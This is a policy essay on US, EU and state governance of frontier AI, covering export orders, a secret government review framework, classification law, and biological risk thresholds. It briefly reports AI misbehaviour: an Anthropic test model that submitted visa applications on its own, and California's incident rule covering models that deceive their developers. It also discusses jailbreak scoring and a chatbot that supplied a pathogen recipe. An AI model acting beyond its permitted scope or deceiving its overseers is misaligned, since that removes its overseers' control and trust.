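Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission before it can sell something. Trump's order expressly declines to create one for AI models. In October, however, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system, one that exists in practice without a law establishing it.

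The table shows how the voluntary and compulsory arrangements differ on paper.

| Arrangement | What starts it | What the company does | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreement | The company chooses to take part | Provides models before or after release | Nothing; taking part is voluntary |
| Framework under the June order | A model meets the classified cyber threshold | May offer up to 30 days' access and choose partners with officials | Nothing; taking part is voluntary |
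| Export order of 12 June | The Commerce Department finds a risk of foreign misuse | Gets a licence before any foreign national uses the model | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Settlement of 30 June | The department lifts the order | Reports risks and cooperates on future releases | The department may reimpose the order |

Anthropic's position after 30 June looks a lot like a licence holder's. It had agreed to cooperate on future releases, and the department could bring back the controls if the company broke that promise. This kind of cooperation had become a condition of Anthropic's doing business abroad, although the order of 2 June presents it as voluntary. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown would have hung over the sale.

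The evidence about other companies is weaker. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 because the government asked. According to Mayer Brown, OpenAI described this as a "short-term step" towards wider availability while officials developed a repeatable process. Its choice was not entirely free, because two weeks earlier it had seen what happened to a competitor. But companies have other reasons to cooperate. RUSI says that a close relationship with the security agencies can help a company win contracts, and that the benefits of being named a trusted partner may outweigh the drawbacks. A company might accept a preview for those reasons even if it did not fear an export order.

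"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes Anthropic's situation in the summer, and it is a plausible but unproven description of the industry's. Settling the question would take a case in which a company refused to cooperate and released a covered model anyway, and no such case is public.

Informal licensing is worse than a licensing law in one respect. A well-written statute would set out what an applicant must show, when the agency must answer, and who hears an appeal. Anthropic instead got a letter on a Friday evening that did not describe the problem, and then negotiated a resolution. RUSI argues that without a shared standard each company has to bargain alone, and that a company already designated a supply-chain risk has little power to refuse.

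A licensing law could have serious faults of its own. It might take years to pass, and by then the models it describes might no longer exist. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, but it can afford lawyers and testers that a smaller rival may not have. An agency can also delay a useful model for months, and no one may be able to show that the delay was a mistake.

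Some of what is missing could be in place before a law passes. Anthropic has begun drafting a common way to score jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure, so officials using the scale would have had little reason to withdraw Fable.

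Several of the companies drafting the scale sell the models, so they have a commercial interest in low scores. A government could still use the scale if its own officials decided which scores should lead to action and CAISI did the scoring. Biology would need a different version, because turning a jailbreak into a biological attack involves laboratory work. A low score for ease of use might reflect only how little anyone knows about that stage.

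### The position in December 2026

The administration has since added a task force and promises from companies, but no public rule on biology. *AISN #83* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary commitments on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which presumably means that it can't be enforced in court.

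The task force, which Trump named the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it had 120 days from then to settle how the government should handle the technology, which gives it until 12 February 2027. The task force agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, with biosecurity and dual-use applications as one of three subjects. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

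Biology is therefore on the agenda, but there is no public sign that it is part of the threshold. The framework could cover biology, since Conner found in October that it was still unpublished, but Rozen's report of the August tests mentions only hacking. Conner also says it is an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, UK AISI, whose published results are among the few that outsiders can read, could lose the kind of early access it had to Fable 5.

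The task force is moving faster on a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not say what they would do to a company that reported late, but after June no developer will assume they would do nothing. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A reporting system built around such misbehaviour by models might not catch a scientist patiently asking a well-behaved model about pathogens.

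Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues that biology needs clear triggers for action before a crisis, not just voluntary safeguards. The June events support him, because officials had to decide in days what a jailbreak meant, with no agreed measure of severity. A biological finding would probably be harder to interpret.

Suppose a developer told the government in December 2026 that its new model had crossed CB-2. CAISI could test the model if the developer agreed. The NSA's threshold would apply only if the model was also good enough at hacking. The Commerce Department could send another export letter, but that would cut off American users only if the company again had to shut the model down for everyone. No public rule names the official who would decide among these options or sets a deadline.

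## Whether models, thresholds or test results should be classified

The US government may already have decided how to handle a model with dangerous biological abilities, but it has not published its framework for reviewing new models. It could also keep secret its test questions, the results, and the models themselves, including their weights.

Information becomes classified when a government formally decides that disclosing it would damage national security. Only people who have a security clearance and need the information for their work may then see it. Commercial confidentiality is looser, because a company can show a private document to anyone who signs an agreement, including a foreign virologist with no clearance.

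### Test questions

Testers do not need classification to stop models from memorising their questions. Keeping the questions private is enough, as Scale AI does with DualChem.

Classification makes more sense when the test questions are themselves dangerous. A test that covered every obstacle to making a weapon would list them for an attacker, and its answer key would explain how to overcome them. SecureBio avoided this problem by leaving hazardous material out of its virology test, but that made the test less relevant to a real attack. Testers with clearances could ask about such material directly.

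US nuclear weapons scientists have tested Anthropic's models in this way. From April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, questioned Claude in a top-secret environment to see whether it would reveal sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic could not have done this alone because judging whether an answer about bomb design is correct can require classified knowledge.

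In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA and the laboratories. In early tests, it distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy. The NNSA had written a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's engineers, who used the list to create artificial conversations. Anthropic therefore got a safeguard based on classified knowledge without needing access to it.

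This would be harder to copy in biology. Most of the science a tester needs is in journals, and most of the people who know it best work at universities and companies and have no clearance. OpenAI is retiring two of its own biology tests because it found flaws in them. Fewer good virologists could check a classified test for such flaws, so it could easily be worse than a private one.

### Detailed results

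A single result can be valuable to someone building a weapon. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how the physicist Leo Szilard and others began withholding papers before the US government had any system of nuclear secrecy. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work very well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured graphite's suitability incorrectly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of.

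Suppose an attacker is considering ten approaches, only one of which works, and each takes six months to try. Trying them in random order would take 5.5 attempts on average, or almost three years. A report that a model had succeeded with a particular approach would cut this to six months.

However, a report can leave out the approach. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly publish scores and general descriptions of what their models do badly, which would not save an attacker much time. The scores do show which models are strongest in biology, but an attacker would probably try those anyway. The risk of helping attackers is therefore a good reason to protect the details of a test, but a weak reason to hide its score or the fact that a model has crossed a threshold.

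Biologists have already tried to publish findings without their details. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals. The methods would have gone only to scientists who needed them. Nobody found a quick way to decide who qualified. The board changed its recommendation in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full. A government that wants to restrict the details of a model's test results should therefore decide who may see them before it has any results to share.

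If a secret test showed that a new model made one kind of attack much easier, many people outside the security agencies would need to know early. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) points out that vaccines, stockpiles of equipment and systems for detecting new pathogens all take a long time to prepare. Most of the people preparing these defences work in companies, hospitals and foreign health ministries. The paper also warns that security agencies are biased towards secrecy and might test models in settings where companies and the public have few ways to challenge the findings.

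At the end of June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter asking two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo, citing a *Wall Street Journal* article, named one of those officials, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, among those who gave the order.

Any halt was incomplete, because NIST lists later CAISI work on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. These could reasonably be treated differently, since Z.ai published the weights and CAISI did not need the company's confidential cooperation to test them. But if CAISI reported only on foreign models, Americans would learn more about the risks of Z.ai's products than about the risks of the models most of them use.

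### Intelligence that companies lack

Secrecy also keeps useful information from developers, so they have to guess who would misuse their models. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that developers focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and too little on states and organised groups, partly because they lack the classified intelligence to judge those threats. They add that tests for pandemic viruses reveal little about chemical weapons or explosives, which involve different technical steps.

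Governments can't see how suspicious users behave or what unreleased models can do. Some of this information reaches them through personal contact. Hersman and Nelson recount that in 2023 the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande brought a sealed container of test tubes to a White House office building. He told officials that the tubes held ingredients for a pandemic agent and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. This private warning depended on one expert getting a meeting.

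In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes a permanent "AI Threat Fusion Center" where officials and company staff would routinely share information. Hersman formerly directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction. She wants the centre to start with biology, run classified tests of frontier models, and judge which findings are too dangerous to publish. Companies would report suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and answers, and new model abilities. Officials would give the companies intelligence, often in shortened versions that people with lower clearances could read.

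Export and nonproliferation laws restrict sharing information that could help someone make a weapon. A company that finds its model can produce such information may commit an offence by sending the finding to the wrong person, so its lawyers could reasonably advise it to tell nobody. Other plans for sharing information could easily overlook this problem, but Hersman proposes legal protection for companies that report in good faith, similar to the protection a 2015 law gives companies that share information about cyber threats.

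She also wants a firewall to stop officials from using what companies share for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". After the June export order, few companies would join without one. But it would have to be narrow. If a company told the centre that its new model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist, the government might need to delay the release, which the company might well consider punitive. The rule should forbid fines based on a voluntary report but let officials act to prevent an attack.

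Companies would not send the centre identifiable user logs either. This would protect ordinary users, but the centre could not tell a company whether an intelligence agency was already watching a scientist who asked about pathogens. Name checks for trusted access would need a separate arrangement with its own rules.

Clearances would limit the centre too. Hersman expects only a small number of company staff, all US citizens, to get access, although many people who build AI models are foreign. A few cleared employees could tell their colleagues to block a type of request without explaining why. That would work for a classifier, as it did with the NNSA, but if a company cancelled a release, it would find it harder to justify the decision to staff who could not see the reason.

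### The unpublished framework

The June order classified the government's cyber tests and left the NSA's director to decide which models were covered. It did not classify the voluntary framework for working with companies, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Policymakers therefore expected to read the framework when officials finished it in August. A White House official told Axios that just because things were unclassified, the administration was not going to "broadcast them to everyone". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that the framework was not classified.

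Some of its contents leaked the next day, 4 August, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not define "state of the art" or "national security risk". While the government reviews a model, the developer must limit employees' access to it, store it in a high-security environment, and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

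This definition is broader than the cyber threshold in the June order. A model with unusual biological abilities and mediocre hacking skills could easily pose a national security risk, so the framework may cover biology, though a company that has read it might still be unsure. Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reported that, according to a source, the definition amounts to the government telling developers "you know what I mean".

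Governments have good reasons to keep an exact threshold secret. A company that knew the passing score could train its model to fall just below it, and a foreign government could learn which abilities US agencies fear or cannot detect. In cybersecurity, the threshold might also reveal what the NSA can do. These reasons apply to the scores and the test questions, but they do not justify hiding who reviews a model, how long the review takes or how a developer can object. Anthropic and OpenAI publish definitions of their biological thresholds without revealing how to make a weapon.

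Secrecy also makes a voluntary system less useful. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew almost nothing about. It asked the White House why the framework was private and got no answer. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry, like the public, did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. Many of the companies left out have weaker general models, so leaving them out may not matter much for hacking. It could matter more for biology, because a small company with a specialised biology model might never learn that the government wanted to see the model.

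### The lawsuit

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that the complaint, filed in federal court in Washington, describes a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that frontier models need rigorous testing, but that the public deserves to know how officials choose which models companies may release. A week after the lawsuit, Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right were also asking the White House to publish the framework.

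The government soon released 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms for joining a government clearinghouse for software flaws, the list of trusted partners, and the legal authority for these arrangements. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

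The refusal came in a letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of the 30 records, which total 60 pages:

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; privileged communications |
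| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

The national security ground applies only to properly classified information, so the government now treats at least part of the framework as classified. That is hard to reconcile with what the White House official told Axios in August. Both positions could be correct, because officials may classify a document after someone has requested it if a senior official takes part in the decision. But White House staff had already gone through the framework with companies on 4 August. If any of the companies' employees there lacked clearance, the parts they saw can hardly have been secret at the time.

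The claim of privilege seems stronger for the draft order than for the framework. Officials need to discuss drafts and get legal advice in private, but that is a weaker reason to withhold a finished policy that they have explained to outside companies.

In the list, the government describes the 28 messages as identifying partners "cleared" for early access, and writes that it took the names from customer lists that developers had submitted. Companies therefore seem to propose the trusted partners, and officials seem to decide which of them get the model first. It is reasonable for a company to keep its customer list private, but the government could publish the criteria for clearing a customer without naming anyone.

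Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed in November, and no later ruling appears to be public. Judges usually defer to the government on what would damage national security, so Protect Democracy could lose its claim to the framework even if keeping it secret is unwise.

### Who checks a secret threshold

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside has the access to catch a mistake. The federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and do not depend on AI developers for money.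 Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

This would be a clear improvement and would not require the government to reveal its threshold. Its main weakness is that the proposed assessors already work for the agencies whose judgements they would check. They would have little reason to favour OpenAI or Anthropic, but they might be slow to contradict the NSA.

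The federation also chose these centres for their experience in AI and cybersecurity. A biological threshold would need different assessors. The Department of Homeland Security has sponsored a research centre of the same kind for biodefence, which would be an obvious place to find them.

### Whether the law can make a model secret

Classifying a model would go much further than keeping a test or threshold secret, and existing US law provides no clear way to classify a biology model trained by a private company.

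Ordinary classification depends mainly on who controls the information. Under President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it or had it produced, or controls it. They could classify their own tests of Claude Mythos, since the order lists weapons of mass destruction among the subjects that can be classified. They could not simply classify the model's weights, because Anthropic owns them. The government could gain control of a model by funding its development or buying it, but only if the developer agreed.

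Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", so it is classified from the moment anyone works it out, regardless of who owns it. This applies even to a student using only library books. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, think that a model's instructions for building a nuclear bomb could easily fall under this rule. They distinguish between closed models, whose developers can filter the answers, and open-weight models, whose weights might count as secret if anyone could extract nuclear information from them.

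The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons and the materials for them secret from the moment it is created. No equivalent law covers dangerous biology. A model's output could violate the act by explaining how to build a bomb, but not by explaining how to make a pathogen.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work in any field, including biology. Defence agencies can inspect patent applications, and the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if disclosure would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year but is renewable, and the inventor can ask for compensation. Several thousand orders are in force. However, the process starts with a patent application, so it does not reach training methods that a developer keeps as trade secrets. A secrecy order on a training method also would not by itself stop the developer from selling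 access to a finished model.

In export control, "classifying" a product means assigning it to a category of controlled goods. According to the Harvard Law Review, the Trump administration in May 2025 rescinded the rule that would have created such a category for model weights. If the category returned, it would limit foreign access to a model without making the model secret.

Congress would therefore probably have to pass a new law. Mark and Scher expect courts to require clear authority from Congress for new powers this broad. Just Security similarly argues that the president would need a statute to require approval before models are released.

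### What free speech allows

A new law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher think it probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights. Their main precedent is a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, a researcher who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. A lower court treated the program as speech. The appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only instructs a machine, and weights are closer to the second kind because nobody can read them as an argument. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the question is still open.

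An order forbidding a scientist to publish a paper would face a much stricter test. Judges call such an order a prior restraint and presume it is unconstitutional. In the 1971 case about the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, one justice suggested that the government must show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher apply the same standard to laws that would classify AI research. They think courts would be more likely to uphold a licensing system for models, provided it gives developers fair procedures.

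The US government could therefore find it easier to restrict a model than to stop an outside researcher from publishing a study of it. A detailed recipe for a pandemic agent might meet the strict test, but a table of scores or a statement that a model had crossed CB-2 almost certainly would not.

Contracts avoid much of this problem. People who accept a clearance also accept limits on what they can publish, and an outside tester can agree to let a company or agency remove hazardous details. Such agreements are probably the best way to protect results, since they need no new law, but they don't bind someone who makes the same discovery independently.

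### Commercial models on secret networks

Government agencies already use commercial models for classified work. In 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated network for US intelligence agencies, and in June 2025 Anthropic announced a set of Claude models for customers who work with classified information.

Using a model for classified work does not make the underlying model secret. An analyst's questions and the model's answers may be classified because they concern secret subjects, while the public uses a model with the same or similar weights. If an agency trains its own copy further on secret documents, the copy may contain information from them, and the agency can classify that copy. Anthropic or OpenAI would still own the original and could sell it to a hospital.

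A government can use a frontier model to study biological threats, with secret data and without the safeguards on the public version, while others continue to use the model. If its scientists find something dangerous, they can classify the finding.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

People who want to classify advanced models often point to nuclear weapons, whose designs governments have kept secret for eighty years. Nine countries have them, and there is no widely publicised case of a terrorist group having one. Secrecy probably helped, but Mark and Scher note that its contribution may have been indirect. Much of the basic science was public before the Manhattan Project, and a bomb also requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which can only be produced in enormous facilities.

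In 1976, the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips used public sources to design a nuclear weapon on paper, and the government classified the design. Phillips himself concluded that plutonium needed stronger safeguards.

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public information and interviews. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together, and a judge blocked it. This argument would apply well to AI models, which are good at combining scattered facts. But the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, and the article came out later that year.

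Secrecy would be harder to maintain in biology. US policy since 1985 has been to leave the results of basic university research unrestricted as far as possible. Scientists worldwide publish research on pathogens, mostly to fight them, and a developer can train a model on their papers without access to any secret. Classifying one company's model would not stop another company from training on the same papers, perhaps in a country where the classification order had no force.

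Classification would also destroy most of the model's value. A bomb design has almost no civilian use, whereas Mythos 5.1 is already very good at designing proteins that could become medicines. If it were classified, a drug company could not let foreign employees use it, and most universities could not use it at all. Officials could not avoid this by classifying only the dangerous part, because the model uses the same knowledge to design a treatment as to redesign a virus.

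The comparison fits some specialised models better. Classifying a model trained mainly to design weapons would do very little harm to medicine. Such a model would probably belong to a government already, and ordinary classification would cover it.

### Abilities too dangerous for any company

The best argument for classifying some models is that their abilities may be too dangerous for any private company to hold, however useful they are. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) compares the leading AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons laboratories. Although Arnold has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, he would treat the highest-risk models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Staff working on these models would need clearances and government vetting. He would require secrecy for the weights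 and new methods of intermediate-risk models, and leave low-risk models unregulated.

Arnold is mainly worried that China will steal advanced AI, but his argument also applies to biology. Suppose a model could guide a small team through every stage of making a pathogen worse than COVID-19, and no safeguard reliably distinguished this work from drug design. Few people would be comfortable leaving that model with a company whose contractors had once worked without its biological filters. Classifying the model would be a large loss to medicine, but that loss might be much smaller than the loss from one successful attack.

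This is a strong argument for taking control of such a model away from the company, but a government can do that without keeping the model secret. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold live smallpox virus. The public knows where they are, and the World Health Organization inspects them. A government could likewise require a developer to keep a model's weights at a guarded site and limit its most dangerous uses to approved scientists, while telling the public that the model exists and why most people can't have it.

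Countries have promised under the Biological Weapons Convention not to develop biological weapons. If the US government took custody of a model that could design them and classified everything about it, other governments could not tell whether it was working on vaccines or on weapons. Some would probably assume it was developing weapons and want a similar model. The government would also have to guard against its own staff, as the anthrax case at the US Army laboratory showed.

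Arnold's argument is more persuasive for the methods used to build a dangerous model. If a rival learns a cheap way to train one, guarding the original weights achieves very little, just as guarding graphite would have done little once German physicists knew what it was for. Secrecy about methods could delay other developers. It would also raise the First Amendment problem in its hardest form, since researchers normally publish training methods, and it would keep outside safety researchers from studying how the danger arose. A government should ask a company to withhold such a method, as Szilard asked his colleagues, before it tries to forbid publication.

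## Laws and proposals that tie duties to a model's hazard level

Very few models will ever be dangerous enough for a government to lock away. For the rest, a government can pass a law that places stricter duties on developers of more dangerous models, much as laboratories that work with Ebola must follow stricter rules than those that work with yeast. No law in force in December 2026 quite does this. The European Union and California decide which models to regulate mainly by the computing power used to train them, then rely heavily on thresholds that the companies write themselves.

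### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the strictest rules. They apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those with exceptionally strong capabilities. A model ordinarily qualifies once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the European Commission can also designate a smaller model based on its capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model's weights and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

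A frontier model already falls under the Act because of its size, whether or not it crosses a biological threshold. Crossing one matters under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how a developer can meet the Act's general duties. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must assess biological risks, define "risk tiers" (usually levels of ability, much like CB-1 and CB-2), and set out in advance which protections each tier needs. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, writes that a signatory must finish its assessment two weeks before putting a model on the EU market. The signatory can release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

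A company's own threshold therefore has indirect legal force in Europe. A signatory that ignored its own tiers would struggle to show that it complies with the Act. But the company still chooses the tiers, and the Code does not set a maximum number of expected deaths.

The AI Office does not have to accept the company's judgement. It can demand documents and, if they leave doubts, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel can also prompt an investigation by alerting the office. The Commission can then ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. According to CMS, fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, including for refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model. Under the Act's timetable, the power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties did.

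These powers mostly depend on the model being on the EU market. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders, CMS found it unclear whether the Act covered the model, and cited reports that the EU had been largely left out of discussions about it. When Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1, it initially limited access to US organisations. The AI Office may therefore have the least access to a model while its developer considers it too dangerous for general release.

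### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

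Company thresholds have more direct legal force here than in Europe because breaking the published framework is itself a violation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company can change its framework but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have rewritten CB-2, but it would have had to justify the change publicly.

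One drawback of enforcing a company's own promises is that it rewards vague ones. A developer that commits to a specific level of security can be sued for missing it, but the risk is much lower for one that only recommends that level, as Google DeepMind does.

California's fines are small. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, while the EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual turnover is $600 million. In the earlier hypothetical example, where protecting a model cost $100 million, the threat of a $1 million fine would hardly have affected the company's decision. California also does not prohibit a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

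Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, some thefts of weights or losses of control that injure people, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. Crossing a misuse threshold is not an incident by itself. However, large developers must send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The state could learn from these summaries that an unreleased model has crossed a threshold, but perhaps months late.

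The incident rule also does not seem to cover attempted misuse that causes no harm. Panjabi reports that Anthropic has disclosed five cases of biological misuse, including one involving a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Officials would surely want to know about such a case, but SB 53 apparently would not have required Anthropic to report it.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defends the general approach of California's SB 53. Governments that write detailed rules too early may entrench ones that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed. Letting companies design their own practices and then checking them produces evidence for better rules later. This is a reasonable start, but the checking is weak because SB 53 lets California read a company's documents and punish false statements without giving it the right to test the model.

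New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state rewrote it to resemble California's law after Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original imposed duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The rewrite also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

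The final version of New York's RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in some ways. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules. This power may matter more than the fines because the office could respond to new risks without waiting for the legislature.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
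|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes, including fines since August | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| What triggers the main duties | 10²⁵ calculations, or designation by the Commission | 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Frontier model and $500 million in revenue |
| Legal force of the company's own threshold | Indirect, as evidence of compliance | Direct, since the company must follow its framework | Similar to California |
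| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline for incidents | Depends on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Britain has no such law, although its AI Security Institute publishes some of the best tests of these models. In November a parliamentary committee asked for several gaps to be filled, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and to stop them (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

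### What regulators learn about biology

The EU's rules produce more information about biological risk than the American state laws, but much of it is hard to use. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI on 19 October 2026, finds that assessments are difficult to compare across companies because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, use different cutoffs for the same virology test, so an official who reads that two models passed cannot tell whether they met the same standard.

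Companies have also concentrated on the version of a model that ordinary customers get, and GovAI finds that trusted-access programmes receive less consistent attention. As a result, the regulator may be reading about the safer product. This is a serious omission because a vetted virologist may get far more dangerous help from Mythos than any member of the public can get from Fable.

GovAI makes nine recommendations and prioritizes five. Under those five, companies should evaluate the biological risks of trusted access, report how well their safeguards resist misuse, and report uplift in a standard format. They should also set up ways to monitor biological findings after release and pass on serious ones. They should name a response to each capability threshold, so that the AI Office can see in advance what will change when a model crosses it.

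The standard format would probably be the quickest improvement. It could require a company to report who took part in a trial, what help the comparison group had, and the range of results consistent with the data. For the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the entry would list novices as the participants, internet access for the comparison group, and an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Readers could see from that range that the trial had not settled the question. Trials with different tasks would still not be comparable.

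### Proposals that start from an event or an ability

Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, bases his proposal on a decision he faced in 2023. H5N1 had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president immediately. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. They checked records from nearby emergency rooms and found no unusual rise in cases.

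Panjabi wants equally clear triggers for AI. If someone without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that once needed an expert, independent evaluators would have to test models before release. If someone ordered a worrying AI-designed sequence from a DNA supplier, developers of biological design tools would have to add watermarks and ways to trace the tools' output. Proof that AI had greatly reduced the need for hands-on experience would lead to wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories.

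This plan's weakness is that its responses would do the most good before the triggers are activated. Without a watermark, a supplier could have trouble telling that an AI had designed a sequence, so the second trigger might never be activated. The bird flu example worked partly because hospitals were already collecting the data. A government that adopted Panjabi's triggers would first have to build ways to detect them.

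In the RAND report *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Berke, Haydon, Hoard and colleagues (2026) apply "if-then" rules to AI tools made specifically for biology. They match particular hazardous abilities with policy responses, including preparations officials can make before any tool has the ability. They argue that no mechanism now ties guardrails to specific advances. That claim is too strong for frontier models, since company thresholds do this imperfectly, but it is much closer to the truth for specialised tools.

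Evo 2, a model that analyses and designs DNA sequences, shows why specialised tools need different triggers. Training it took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a fifth of the EU's limit and a fiftieth of California's. It is also probably not a general-purpose model under EU law. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a separate limit of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered Evo 2, but President Trump repealed the order in January 2025. That limit was also based on computing power, so it would have applied equally to a harmless model of plant genes and a tool for redesigning viruses. The RAND approach avoids this problem because it is based on what a tool can do.

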